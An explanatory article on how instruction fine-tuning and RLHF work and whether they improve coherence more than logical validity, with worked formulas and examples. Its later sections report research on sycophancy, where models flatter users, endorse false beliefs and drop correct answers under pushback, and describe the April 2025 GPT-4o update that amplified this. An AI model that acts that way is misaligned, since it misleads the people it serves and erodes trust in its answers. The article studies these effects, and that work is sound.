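# Instruction fine-tuning and RLHF: what they do for the coherence and logical validity of model outputs

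## The two training stages and the qualities they are meant to improve

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, to produce a base model. Everything they do to the model after that is called post-training. Its two classic stages are instruction fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to produce responses that people rate highly.

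People often claim that instruction fine-tuning and RLHF make a model's output more coherent and more logical. To test this claim, we need to know what each stage optimises and define "coherent" and "logical", since a text can easily be one without the other.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model produces text by drawing a next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word, according to its probabilities, adding that token to the input, and repeating. It continues a question as it would the opening of any document, so the output may be an answer or more questions. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that more questions may follow because training text contains lists of questions. In the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of "What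 is the capital of France?", which a base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then about Italy.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the InstructGPT models, traces the problem to the training objective. GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is not the task a user has in mind. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more phrases of the same kind. The research paper behind the announcement, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), includes several such outputs. One prompt defines "serendipity" and asks for a sentence that uses the word. GPT-3 produced another, incorrect definition followed by the same request, then did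 so twice more.

A base model's continuation can contain the right answer and still be incoherent. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gave the correct name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling regulation and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. On this one prompt, post-training does seem to improve coherence, but it doesn't change correctness.

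Models learn the chat format during post-training. Chat systems use special tokens to mark off the user's text and the model's text, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the small base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when its input contained these tokens.

A base model that fails to answer a question may still be able to answer it. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, the output they print turned the question into a multiple-choice quiz, but they note that GPT-3 answered the question about half the time. A common remedy is few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few worked examples before the request so that an answer becomes the natural continuation. However, this makes it harder to compare base and tuned models fairly. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how models describe abstract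 concepts, the task was to list four properties. With one example in the prompt, more than half of the base models' outputs could not be read as such a list. Three examples fixed this for two base models but not for two larger ones. When the researchers chose the extra examples to favour one kind of property, the base models' answers shifted towards that kind by 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for the tuned models. A measured difference between a base model and its tuned version can therefore come from the tuning, the format, or the examples added to get round the format.

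### Instruction fine-tuning

Instruction fine-tuning keeps the loss function of pretraining and changes the text. Developers collect pairs of an instruction x and a good response y, and adjust the model so that it gives the response a higher probability. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write out the loss, the quantity that training drives down. For one pair it is

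loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the model and yₜ is the token at position t of the response. Training averages this over all the pairs. A token that had a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token that had a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The sum runs over the response only. The instruction appears as a condition, and developers leave its tokens out of the loss so that, as Lambert explains, the model learns to produce responses and not to predict what users will type. In current practice the pair also sits inside a chat template, the set of special tokens mentioned above. The last of these before the response is a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and after enough training an answer is what nearly always follows it.

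A prompt from Ouyang and colleagues' dataset illustrates this. It contains a news passage about unemployment in the United States six months into the coronavirus pandemic, and a request for one bullet point of evidence for a positive trend in the job market and one for a negative trend, each starting with a hyphen and a capital letter and ending with a full stop. GPT-3 continued the news article, adding statistics and a quotation from an economist that were not in the passage. One of the labellers, whom OpenAI had hired to write example answers, wrote two short bullets saying that the jobless rate went from 15% in April to 8.4% in August and that jobless claims increased from 860,000 to 870,000.

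Fine-tuning on this pair raises the probability of two short bullets after similar requests, which is most of what the developers want from it. But the labeller got the earlier number of claims wrong, which the passage gives as 866,000. The loss treats this error like every other token in the demonstration, so a model that gives a high probability to the true figure has a higher loss on this example than one that gives a high probability to the false figure. The same would be true if the demonstration contained a "therefore" that didn't follow from anything before it.

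Even within this stage, a model can assign less probability to the labellers' text while people rate its output higher. Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, but they trained for sixteen passes because further training raised both the human ratings and their reward model's scores.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

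A demonstration shows one acceptable response, but not which of the model's own responses are better than others or which to avoid. RLHF provides that information, and it scores each response as a whole, whereas fine-tuning trains the model token by token.

It begins with comparisons. The fine-tuned model produces several responses to the same prompt and a person ranks them. In the InstructGPT project a labeller ranked between four and nine at a time, and a ranking of that size yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The developers then train a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer they have replaced so that it outputs a single number r(y) for a response y to a given prompt. The link between numbers and rankings is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for contests between two items:

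P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. Adding a hundred to every score would not change the predictions, so no score by itself marks a response as good. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention at the average score of the labellers' own demonstrations.

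In the last step the developers change the language model so that its responses score highly. They do not let it go wherever the reward leads, because the reward model is only an approximation, reliable for text like the text it was fitted on. The objective therefore has a second part, a penalty for distance from the starting model π₀. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a theoretical study of why tuned models endorse users' false beliefs, write it as

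maximise E[r(y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the model π produces. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over those same responses of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The number β is the optimisation strength: a larger β makes distance cheaper and so pushes harder towards reward. (Ouyang and colleagues and Lambert use β for the factor in front of the penalty, the inverse of this one.)

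If one could choose the probabilities freely, the best choice would have an exact form. It takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(β r(y)), and rescales so that everything sums to one. The rescaling drops out when one compares two responses:

π(y)/π(y′) = π₀(y)/π₀(y′) × exp(β(r(y) − r(y′)))

Suppose a crisp pair of bullets about the job market and a rambling paragraph start out equally likely, and labellers prefer the bullets 73% of the time. The bullets then score one point higher. With β = 1, the optimum makes them 2.7 times as likely as the paragraph, and with β = 3, about twenty times as likely. Real training only approximates this optimum. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), draws responses, scores them, and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring ones become more likely.

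To find how strong the penalty should be, Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values and had people rate the outputs. Outputs were poor with no penalty and with a penalty factor of 2 (β = 0.5 in the formula above). Ratings were highest at factors of about 0.01 to 0.02 (β between 50 and 100).

The finished model answered the request about the job market with two bullets, using hyphens, capitals and full stops as the prompt had asked. The first gives as a positive sign that recent job gains "have been greater than in prior months", whereas the passage reports that the pace of gains had slowed. The second gives "slower growth" as the negative sign, which agrees with the passage but is hard to reconcile with the first bullet. A single sample from a 2022 model can't show how often such errors occur, but it does show that an answer can follow its instructions exactly and read smoothly while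 misreporting its source and nearly contradicting itself.

### The InstructGPT results

InstructGPT set the pattern for the whole pipeline. About 40 contractors did the labelling. The fine-tuning set held roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, the reward-model set 33,000 prompts with rankings, and the reinforcement-learning set 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. The team tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

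The main measure was how often labellers preferred one model's output to another's, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions, so some of the advantage over plain GPT-3 came from format, which a good prompt could supply. Few-shot prompting improved ratings over plain GPT-3, fine-tuning on demonstrations improved them further, and RLHF improved them again. Labellers also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models in much the same way.

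InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, it made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, it gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

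Other scores fell, including those on DROP, a reading test whose questions require counting, comparing and adding up facts from a passage. Without examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the largest InstructGPT scored 15.2. The score measures overlap with a short reference answer, so it penalises wordy answers, and with a few examples in the prompt the gap shrank to 35.3 against 33.3. The lower score is therefore weak evidence of lost reasoning ability. Still, labellers preferred InstructGPT even though it scored lower on DROP, so their preference alone could not show that the model was better across the board.

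A comparison with two other fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 supports the same conclusion. The team trained these on FLAN and T0, large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, most of which have answers that a program can check. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to them 78% and 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and question answering, the main tasks in the academic collections, made up about 18%. None of the use categories in the data is specifically for proofs or mathematics.

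The labellers' instructions show which qualities the project aimed for. In the final evaluation, labellers were told to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpfulness included using clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask and not rambling. Truthfulness included giving accurate information and not inventing details. For each output, labellers rated overall quality on a seven-point scale and answered eleven yes-or-no items, such as whether the output followed the instruction, made things up, contained violence or expressed an opinion. None of the items covered whether the conclusions followed from the reasons given. During training, unlike in the final evaluation, labellers were told to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness.

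### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use this sequence, but each part of it has changed. Many now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, starts from the exact solution given above and turns it round. If the optimal model multiplies π₀(y) by exp(β r(y)), then the reward must equal (1/β) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the quantity cancels, which leaves

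P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid((1/β)(log π(y)/π₀(y) − log π(y′)/π₀(y′)))

Every term on the right-hand side is a probability from the model in training or from its starting point, so developers can fit the language model to the comparisons directly. This procedure is much simpler and targets the same set of preferences. Because only the gap between the two responses counts, DPO often has the side effect of lowering the probability of the preferred response too, provided that the probability of the rejected one falls further.

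Other language models have also partly replaced the people who wrote demonstrations and compared outputs, which Lambert describes as a broad shift from human to synthetic data. Tülu 3, a fully published 2024 recipe, used about a million instruction examples, mostly text from stronger models such as GPT-4o, and then about a million preference pairs. InstructGPT had used only thousands of prompts at each stage.

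The largest addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches a reference or whether a program passes its tests. Tülu 3's training ended with a small RLVR run on about 10,000 prompts. The training of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous in 2025, relied mainly on RLVR and combined automatic checks with preference rewards only in its last stage. R1's reinforcement learning took about 5% as many processor hours as pretraining its base model, and Lambert reports that the share has been growing since. Some 2026 recipes first train separate specialist models, nine or more in several cases, and then distil them into one.

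RLVR changes what the reward measures. Shapira and colleagues attribute faults in a verifiable reward to mistakes in its specification, and bias in a reward learned from preferences to what the raters favoured. But automatic checks differ in how much of the reasoning they test. Comparing the last line of a solution with a reference answer tests only that line. A proof checker also tests the steps, because it accepts a formal proof only if the rules allow every step.

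### Coherence, validity, soundness and correctness

"Logical" is a loose word of praise, and it covers at least three properties that logicians and examiners keep apart. Coherence makes a fourth.

A text is coherent if its parts fit together and do not contradict one another. An argument, which is a set of premises with a conclusion, is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, regardless of their subject. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A model's response is correct if its final answer is true or matches the reference, however the model arrived at it.

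| Text | Coherent | Valid | Sound | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every even number is divisible by four. Twelve is even. So twelve is divisible by four. | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Every even number is divisible by four. Ten is even. So ten is divisible by four. | yes | yes | no | no |
| All the nurses here have had the flu vaccine. Some people who have had the vaccine work nights. So some of the nurses work nights. | yes | no | no | perhaps |
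| Three boxes of 14 pens make 44. Two boxes of 9 make 16. So there are 60 pens. | yes | no | no | yes |
| The shop is open every Sunday. The shop never opens on Sundays. So the shop sells pens. | no | yes | no | perhaps |

The arguments about twelve and ten are both valid because they share a valid form, but they also share a false premise. One of them reaches a true conclusion only by luck, so an answer key alone is a poor test of the reasoning.

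The argument about the nurses is invalid because the vaccinated people who work nights might all be porters. In that case both premises would be true and the conclusion false, and one such possible case is enough to make an argument invalid. The flaw is easy to miss because each sentence is plausible, the topic stays the same, and the conclusion is very likely true of any real hospital. People are worse at noticing such flaws when they already believe the conclusion, a tendency known as belief bias.

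The solution to the sum about the pens gives 3 × 14 as 44 and 2 × 9 as 16. The correct products are 42 and 18, but the two errors cancel, so the total of 60 is right, and a program that compares only final answers would give full marks. The last step, adding 44 and 16 to get 60, is arguably valid, but the answer fails as a solution because neither 44 nor 16 follows from the boxes described in the question.

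The two premises of the Sunday argument cannot both be true, so there is no case in which they are true and the conclusion is false, which makes the argument valid by definition. Neither validity nor coherence therefore guarantees the other. Of these properties, only soundness guarantees a true conclusion, and establishing it requires separate checks of the argument's form and the truth of its premises.

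Validity is the right standard when an answer presents its conclusion as something that must follow, as in mathematics, formal logic, much of programming and a fair amount of legal and everyday argument. Other answers can be good without being deductive arguments. Advice on how to sleep better, for example, rests on evidence that makes a conclusion likely without proving it, and a story has no premises.

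InstructGPT's mistakes include a coherent answer based on the false premise that it is important to eat socks after meditating. Asked why this was important, it produced several theories about altered states and new sensory experience, along with caveats that there was no clear answer and that hard scientific evidence was lacking. GPT-3's reply to the same question was a mock catechism about the flavour of the awakened mind, which few people would have mistaken for information.

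### Having a quality and being judged to have it

A text can seem to a reader to have either of these properties without having it. Readers who find a short text coherent are usually right, but their impression of validity can be far from accurate. Whether the conclusion about the nurses follows depends on whether the case of the porters is possible, not on how many readers think it follows.

Preference data record labellers' impressions of which output is better. In the InstructGPT project, two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices with about 72% accuracy. These figures are respectable for judgements of taste and tone, where there may be no correct answer. But if labellers disagree about whether one step in an argument follows from another, somebody is wrong. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this, and treats a split vote as evidence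 that the two responses are close in quality. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, which keeps some bad judgements out of the data but also excludes the hardest reasoning. Most comparisons had a single labeller to limit costs.

The same distinction applies to evaluation results. A win rate of 85% means that people preferred the model's outputs in 85% of comparisons. To show that outputs have become more logically valid, researchers need problems where they can determine which conclusions follow without relying on raters' impressions.

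Neither instruction fine-tuning nor RLHF has a term for validity in its objective, though both are claimed to make a model's outputs more coherent and logical. The fine-tuning loss depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues write that training on long worked solutions compels a model to internalise the causal structure of a problem. That may be what models learn, but it doesn't follow from the loss, which has the same value for any text with the same token probabilities, sound or not. Their survey also gives a reason for caution, citing 2025 work by Chandra and colleagues in which worked solutions paraphrased by a language model were sometimes better training material than handmade ones, even when the paraphrases contained errors.

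RLHF can favor valid arguments only through the reward. Suppose the reward model gives the same score to two responses to the same prompt, one with a valid argument and one with a gap in it. The factor exp(β(r(y) − r(y′))) is then exactly 1, so at the optimum their relative odds are the same as in the starting model, however large β is. The reward model also gives only one score to the whole response, so a bad step in the middle lowers the score only if it worsens the overall impression.

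The training objectives have no explicit term for coherence, logical validity or truth. The model learns these qualities indirectly, from what demonstrators write and what raters prefer. Careful demonstrations make careful arguments more likely, and raters who prefer sound derivations to broken ones make sound derivations more likely. How much of each quality the model acquires depends on how reliably a person comparing two answers can tell when it is missing.

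## Why training on human ratings can raise coherence more than validity

RLHF makes high-scoring responses more common, along with any other properties those responses tend to have. If coherent answers score well, and coherent answers are valid slightly more often than incoherent ones, then validity rises slightly even if no rater checks it. Shapira and colleagues derived an exact formula for such side effects while studying sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is false. The formula holds for any property of a response, including coherence and validity.

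### How much a property changes

Take a single prompt, and let g(y) be 1 if the response y has some property and 0 if it does not. The average of g is then the share of responses with the property. Write E₀ for an average over the responses of the starting model π₀, usually a fine-tuned one. In this notation, the ideal tuned model described earlier is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z, with Z = E₀[exp(β r)]

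Each response has a weight, exp(β r(y)), and Z is the average weight. To see why no other model does better, take the rearrangement behind DPO, r(y) = (1/β)(log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + log Z), and substitute it into the RLHF objective. For any model π,

E[r] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term on the right is the same for every π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best choice.

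After tuning, the share of responses with the property is E₀[g exp(β r)] / Z. Before tuning it was E₀[g]. Subtracting one from the other gives the theorem:

change in the share = (E₀[g exp(β r)] − E₀[g] × Z) / Z = Cov₀(g, exp(β r)) / Z

Cov₀ is the covariance across the starting model's responses. It is positive when responses with the property have above-average weights and negative when their weights are below average. For a yes-or-no property, the same quantity equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where p is the original share, m₁ is the average weight of responses that have the property and m₀ is the average weight of those that lack it. If the starting model never gives a valid argument in response to some prompt, p is zero and reweighting cannot produce one.

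The theorem describes an idealised optimum that real training only approximates, so it is more useful for judging which way training pushes a model than for predicting where the model will end up.

### A worked example

Suppose that 20% of the starting model's answers to some prompt are coherent and valid, 40% are coherent but invalid, 10% are incoherent but valid, and 30% are neither, so 60% are coherent and 30% are valid. The table shows the ideal result of training with three different sets of weights. Each set lists its weights in the same order as the four kinds of answer. All the numbers are illustrative.

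| What raters reward | Weights | Coherent | Valid | Valid if β doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (the starting model) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Coherence only | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 86% | 32% | 33% |
| Coherence, and slightly more if the answer is confident and invalid | 4, 5, 1, 1 | 88% | 28% | 24% |
| Coherence and validity | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 86% | 49% | 66% |

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the ratio of two answers' weights at β = 1 is also the odds that raters choose the first answer over the second. If the coherent answer has a weight of 4 and the other has a weight of 1, raters choose the coherent one 80% of the time.

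When raters notice only coherence, the average weight Z is 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 2.8. The covariance of the weight with coherence is 2.4 − 0.6 × 2.8 = 0.72, and its covariance with validity is 0.9 − 0.3 × 2.8 = 0.06. Dividing by Z gives a gain of 26 percentage points for coherence and 2 for validity. Validity rises only because the starting model's coherent answers are valid a little more often than its incoherent ones, a third of the time compared with a quarter. However hard developers train on such ratings, validity can't rise above one third, because valid and invalid coherent answers get the same weight.

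Now suppose that raters slightly prefer confident answers, and that the invalid answers in this model are the more confident ones. Raters choose a coherent invalid answer over a coherent valid one 56% of the time, a difference that a small study could easily miss. Validity falls to 28%. The same raters would still choose the tuned model's answer over the starting model's in 59% of comparisons, because the gain in coherence outweighs everything else they notice. The win rate would therefore show an improvement even though validity had fallen.

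If raters can detect validity, even imperfectly, the result is very different. With weights of 8 and 4, they choose the valid one of two coherent answers two times out of three, which is enough to raise validity to 49%.

Doubling β squares every weight. This has little effect on validity when raters don't notice it, but it greatly amplifies a small bias for or against valid answers. Validity depends mostly on how raters choose between two answers that both read well. The theorem doesn't establish how good they are at this, so it has to be tested in experiments, including those on persuading human evaluators.

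### What reward models respond to

The tuned model learns from the raters through a reward model, which may miss things that careful raters would notice. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this by altering the input to reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. In some tests they removed the question, the first half of the solution steps, the last half, or everything except the final answer. In others they kept the solution whole but paired it with a different question, or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. They then measured how much each change moved the score.

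Removing the question generally affected the scores least, while leaving only the final answer affected them most among the deletions. Changing the numbers in the question also had a large effect, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A question that contradicted the solution therefore changed the scores more than removing the question did.

The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. With 16 answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy averaged 66.5% over four benchmarks. It averaged 66.1% when the reward model scored the solutions without seeing the questions, and 64.4% with no reward model. Most of the benefit of selection therefore remained when the questions were removed. The differences between scoring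 with and without the questions were small, and their direction varied by benchmark. On MATH500, for example, accuracy was slightly higher without the questions.

The question mattered more in a test with a weaker model, whose accuracy averaged 24.8%. Choosing the best of eight answers raised accuracy to 35.2% with the questions included and 32.2% without them. When Xu and colleagues paired the solutions with the wrong questions, accuracy fell to 24.0%, slightly below the model's original average.

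They conclude that reward models assess how coherent a solution is more than whether it solves the problem. The tests partly support this, since a reward model that gives nearly the same ranking without the question can't be relying much on whether the solution answers it. But worked solutions usually repeat the problem's numbers and goal, so deleting the question may remove little information. The tests also show little about whether these reward models can detect a step that doesn't follow, because a derivation can be valid whatever the question was, and none of the alterations put an invalid step into an otherwise intact solution.

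These reward models also differ from those used in RLHF. Their developers trained them on labels of whether a solution or step was correct, not on human preferences. A reward model trained on preferences might be even less sensitive to whether an answer solves the problem, because its labels reflect an overall impression, but that is an inference these experiments don't test.

### Sycophancy in preference data

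Agreement with a false belief is easier to measure than validity, and researchers have looked for it at each stage of training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. All five were sycophantic in several ways. They commented more positively on an argument if the user claimed to like it, and more negatively on the same argument if the user claimed to dislike it. When challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

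To see whether human ratings encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 label each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

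They also examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For 266 common misconceptions, they compared its scores for a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and for replies that corrected the user. The agreeing reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. The results still fit the worked example, since the explained correction scored higher when the error was obvious, but the two kinds of reply scored about equally well when the error was hard to spot.

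Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Reinforcement learning increased some kinds, while best-of-N selection reduced two. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began.

The more recent *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and accounts for whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Some of the apparent reward for flattery in the ratings is therefore a reward for agreeing with users who are right.

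### When ratings favour agreement

When training is weak (β is small), exp(β r) in the covariance formula is approximately 1 + β r, so the change in any property is approximately β times its covariance with the reward itself. Sycophancy then increases if replies that agree with a false belief have a higher average reward than replies that correct it. Shapira and colleagues call this difference in average reward the mean reward gap.

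Strong training can shift replies in the opposite direction from weak training. Suppose that every agreeing reply scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually well explained, score 3. The average correction scores only 0.15, so weak training makes agreement more common. This is still true at β = 1, where the average weights are 2.7 for agreement and 2.0 for correction. At β = 2 the averages are 7.4 and 21, and agreement becomes less common than it was at the start. Exponential weighting favours the highest scores, so the few excellent corrections raise the average weight for correction above that for agreement. In other cases, a few brilliant flattering replies could make flattery more common in the same way.

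The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters, the gap equals the average log-odds with which they choose the agreeing reply. This average can be negative even when raters choose agreement more often than correction. Suppose raters prefer each of nine agreeing replies to a correction 60% of the time, but prefer a tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak training makes agreement slightly rarer. Balancing the political or factual opinions in a dataset doesn't remove the gap, because raters can favour agreement with users on both sides of a question, and the reward model then learns to reward agreement itself.

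Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They used questions to which the user adds a wrong guess or an unfounded challenge, such as asking whether muscle can turn into fat and suggesting that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the majority.

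The gaps predicted how best-of-N selection from a fine-tuned model would affect sycophancy, which rose with N on prompts where the average reward favoured agreement and fell with N on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic overall after PPO tuning.

The researchers caution that the two sets of replies behind the 30–40% estimate came from different instructions and may differ in style as well as in agreement. A supportive reply may be warmer or more assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment, so part of the measured gap could be a reward for tone. Training on that reward would still make agreeing replies more common, but a developer who wanted to fix the problem would need to know whether tone or agreement was being rewarded.

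### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's system prompt, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

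OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together caused the problem. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

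The covariance formula shows how a modest change in the mix of rewards could have caused this. When β is small, the effect of a mixture of rewards is the weighted average of their separate effects. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary reward has a covariance of −1 with sycophancy and the users' ratings have a covariance of +3. If the primary reward makes up 80% of the total and the users' ratings 20%, the average is −0.2, and training reduces sycophancy. If the split is 70% to 30%, the average is +0.2, and training increases sycophancy, even though the covariances are the same and the users' ratings are still the smaller part.

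Thumbs-up ratings may be especially likely to encourage sycophancy, because the person rating the answer also wrote the prompt and so shares any misconception it contains. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent labellers. The GPT-4o case fits the conjecture but can't confirm it, since OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of adding these ratings.

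The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the model because the users had responded well. Its guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

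### Other sources of sycophancy

Biased ratings are only one cause of sycophancy in models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished releases, on multiple-choice questions. They distinguished two behaviours. In the first, the model shifts its answer towards a claim in the prompt. Every base model already did this, and gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger with a record of being wrong. In the second, the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

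The second behaviour came mostly from post-training. When the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, base models largely kept their answers. The fully post-trained models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. But the change had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. In the Tülu 3 series, the supervised fine-tuned model gave way most often, and preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 series, the problem grew at every stage.

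Counting changed answers can also understate how strongly a wrong suggestion influences a model. Yao and colleagues found that post-training widened the lead of a model's chosen answer over the runner-up by a factor of two to twenty. A wrong suggestion in the prompt therefore changed fewer answers after post-training, although its influence was no weaker. The wider lead would also make a model less likely to change a wrong answer when a user rightly corrects it.

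Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when no human raters are involved and no training example contains sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, whose developers used DPO. In much of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Under pressure, the model abandoned 12% of its correct answers before DPO and 32% afterwards. The researchers searched the data but found no examples of a model giving way to a mistaken user.

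If one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the log-ratio of their probabilities, log(p_winner(y)/p_loser(y)). This reward covers every trait in which the two models differ. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to give way under pressure, so the reward favored sycophancy along with whatever made its answers better. When Blank and colleagues trained on this part of the data alone, the sycophancy rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were preferred, it was 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the result.

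The covariance theorem does not cover this effect, because it treats each prompt separately and here training on ordinary prompts changed how the model responded to a user's objection. Real models generalise, so a reward that favours one kind of response in one setting can alter behaviour in others. Training on the preferred responses without the rejected ones produced less than half of the increase.

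### Penalising agreement

If the cause is an unwanted covariance, one remedy is to cancel it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. Let m₁ be the average weight of the agreeing replies and m₀ that of the corrections. When m₁ is larger, the penalty should be

λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)

and otherwise it should be zero. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing reply by m₀/m₁, which makes the two averages equal, and the formula for a yes-or-no property then gives a change of zero. If the averages were 3 and 2, for example, every agreeing reply would lose a third of its weight. The relative odds of any two agreeing replies would stay the same, as would those of any two corrections. Of all the ways to stop sycophancy from increasing, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler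 divergence.

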